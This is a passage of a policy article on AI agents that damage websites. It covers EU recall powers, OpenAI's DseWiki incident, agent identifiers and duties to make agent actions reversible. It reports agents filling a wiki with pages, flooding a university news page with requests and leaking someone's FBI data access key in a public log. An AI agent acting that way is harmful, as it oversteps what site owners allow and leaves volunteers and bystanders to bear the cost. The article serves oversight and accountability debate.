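Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

A recall would reach agents that a block on one wiki can't, but it would also stop everyone else in the EU from using the model. It would be slow, too. Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step, with formal investigations possible later, whereas an administrator can block a bot within minutes of a complaint. A recall is better suited to dealing with a company that keeps releasing dangerous agents than to stopping an agent that is damaging pages now.

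Nolan reported that no law in the United States required OpenAI to disclose the DseWiki incident. OpenAI argued that the industry lacked a standard for such disclosures and published its own framework in mid-September. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, wanted existing transparency laws extended instead, because a voluntary framework depends on each company's willingness to follow it.

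### Who pays when the operator is missing

None of these reports has to go to the person cleaning up. Article 55 requires companies to inform authorities, so a wiki's moderator might still find out from a newspaper which company's agents had filled the site.

Wikipedia's rule also depends on finding the operator, who may use a pseudonym. If the operator stops logging in, nobody can make them repair the damage, so other volunteers do it.

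If the DseWiki moderator spent 40 hours on the clean-up and the work was worth €30 an hour, the bill would be €1,200. OpenAI could easily pay that, but suing to recover it would probably cost the moderator more than €1,200.

Fortune reported that agents also made close to 30 edits to a small chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested one news page tens of thousands of times and left their queries in a public log, along with somebody's access key for FBI crime data. The university could take the log down, but the key's owner, who may have had nothing to do with the agents or the university, would still have to replace the key.

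Larger hosts have staff to deal with such problems, but they also bear the cost. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024. Most of the increase probably didn't come from malfunctioning agents, since many companies collect Wikimedia's pages deliberately. After finding OpenAI's agents on its sites, the foundation complained that AI companies were doing too little to secure their systems and that the burden was "falling onto everyone else". It wants the companies that profit from agents to help repair the damage directly, though it has not proposed an amount or a procedure.

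### Would identifiers help?

A site's operators can send a bill or a request to stop only if they know who runs the agent. Chan and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, proposed giving agents identifiers for this purpose.

The site must be able to verify the identifier. Nolan reported that roughly half the agents' accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen those names. A company could instead sign each request with a secret digital key, and the site could check the signature against a public list. This would also let a site stop all of one company's agents at once without blocking anyone else.

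One objection to identifiers is that the worst agents won't carry them. A site could restrict automated requests that lack an identifier, but that might also shut out researchers and hobbyists. Identified agents would also be easier to block, so some operators would prefer to stay anonymous unless sites gave identified agents a benefit, such as a higher request limit.

Privacy is a harder problem. TomWikiAssist's operator objected when editors tried to find out who he was, and a volunteer who runs a small bot may have good reasons to use a pseudonym. The organisation issuing the identifiers could reveal an operator's name only after serious damage, but people would have to trust it with the names and agree on what counts as serious.

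### A duty to make actions reversible

Chan and colleagues also proposed shared systems for rolling back agents' actions. A law could go further and require operators to make sure others can undo what their agents do. For a file or a database, this might mean saving the old version somewhere the agent can't delete it.

A duty to undo an agent's actions would be harder to meet when those actions affect other people, and impossible to meet when they leak private data. If an agent buys a used car and its operator can cancel the sale a month later, the seller can't safely spend the money. Exchanges limit trade cancellations for the same reason. Operators might also check their agents less carefully if they could return every bad purchase at the seller's expense.

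A narrower duty avoids most of these problems. Before an agent changes anything, its operator would need a saved copy and a log, and a person would have to approve any action that could not be undone by restoring the copy. An inspector could check for the copy and the log before anything went wrong. The disadvantage is that this takes storage and people's time, which would be harder for a volunteer to provide than for OpenAI.

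A duty to make actions reversible would have done little for DseWiki, though, because the moderator could already delete the agents' pages, just not fast enough. It would have helped only if OpenAI had also been required to reverse the actions itself or pay someone to do it.
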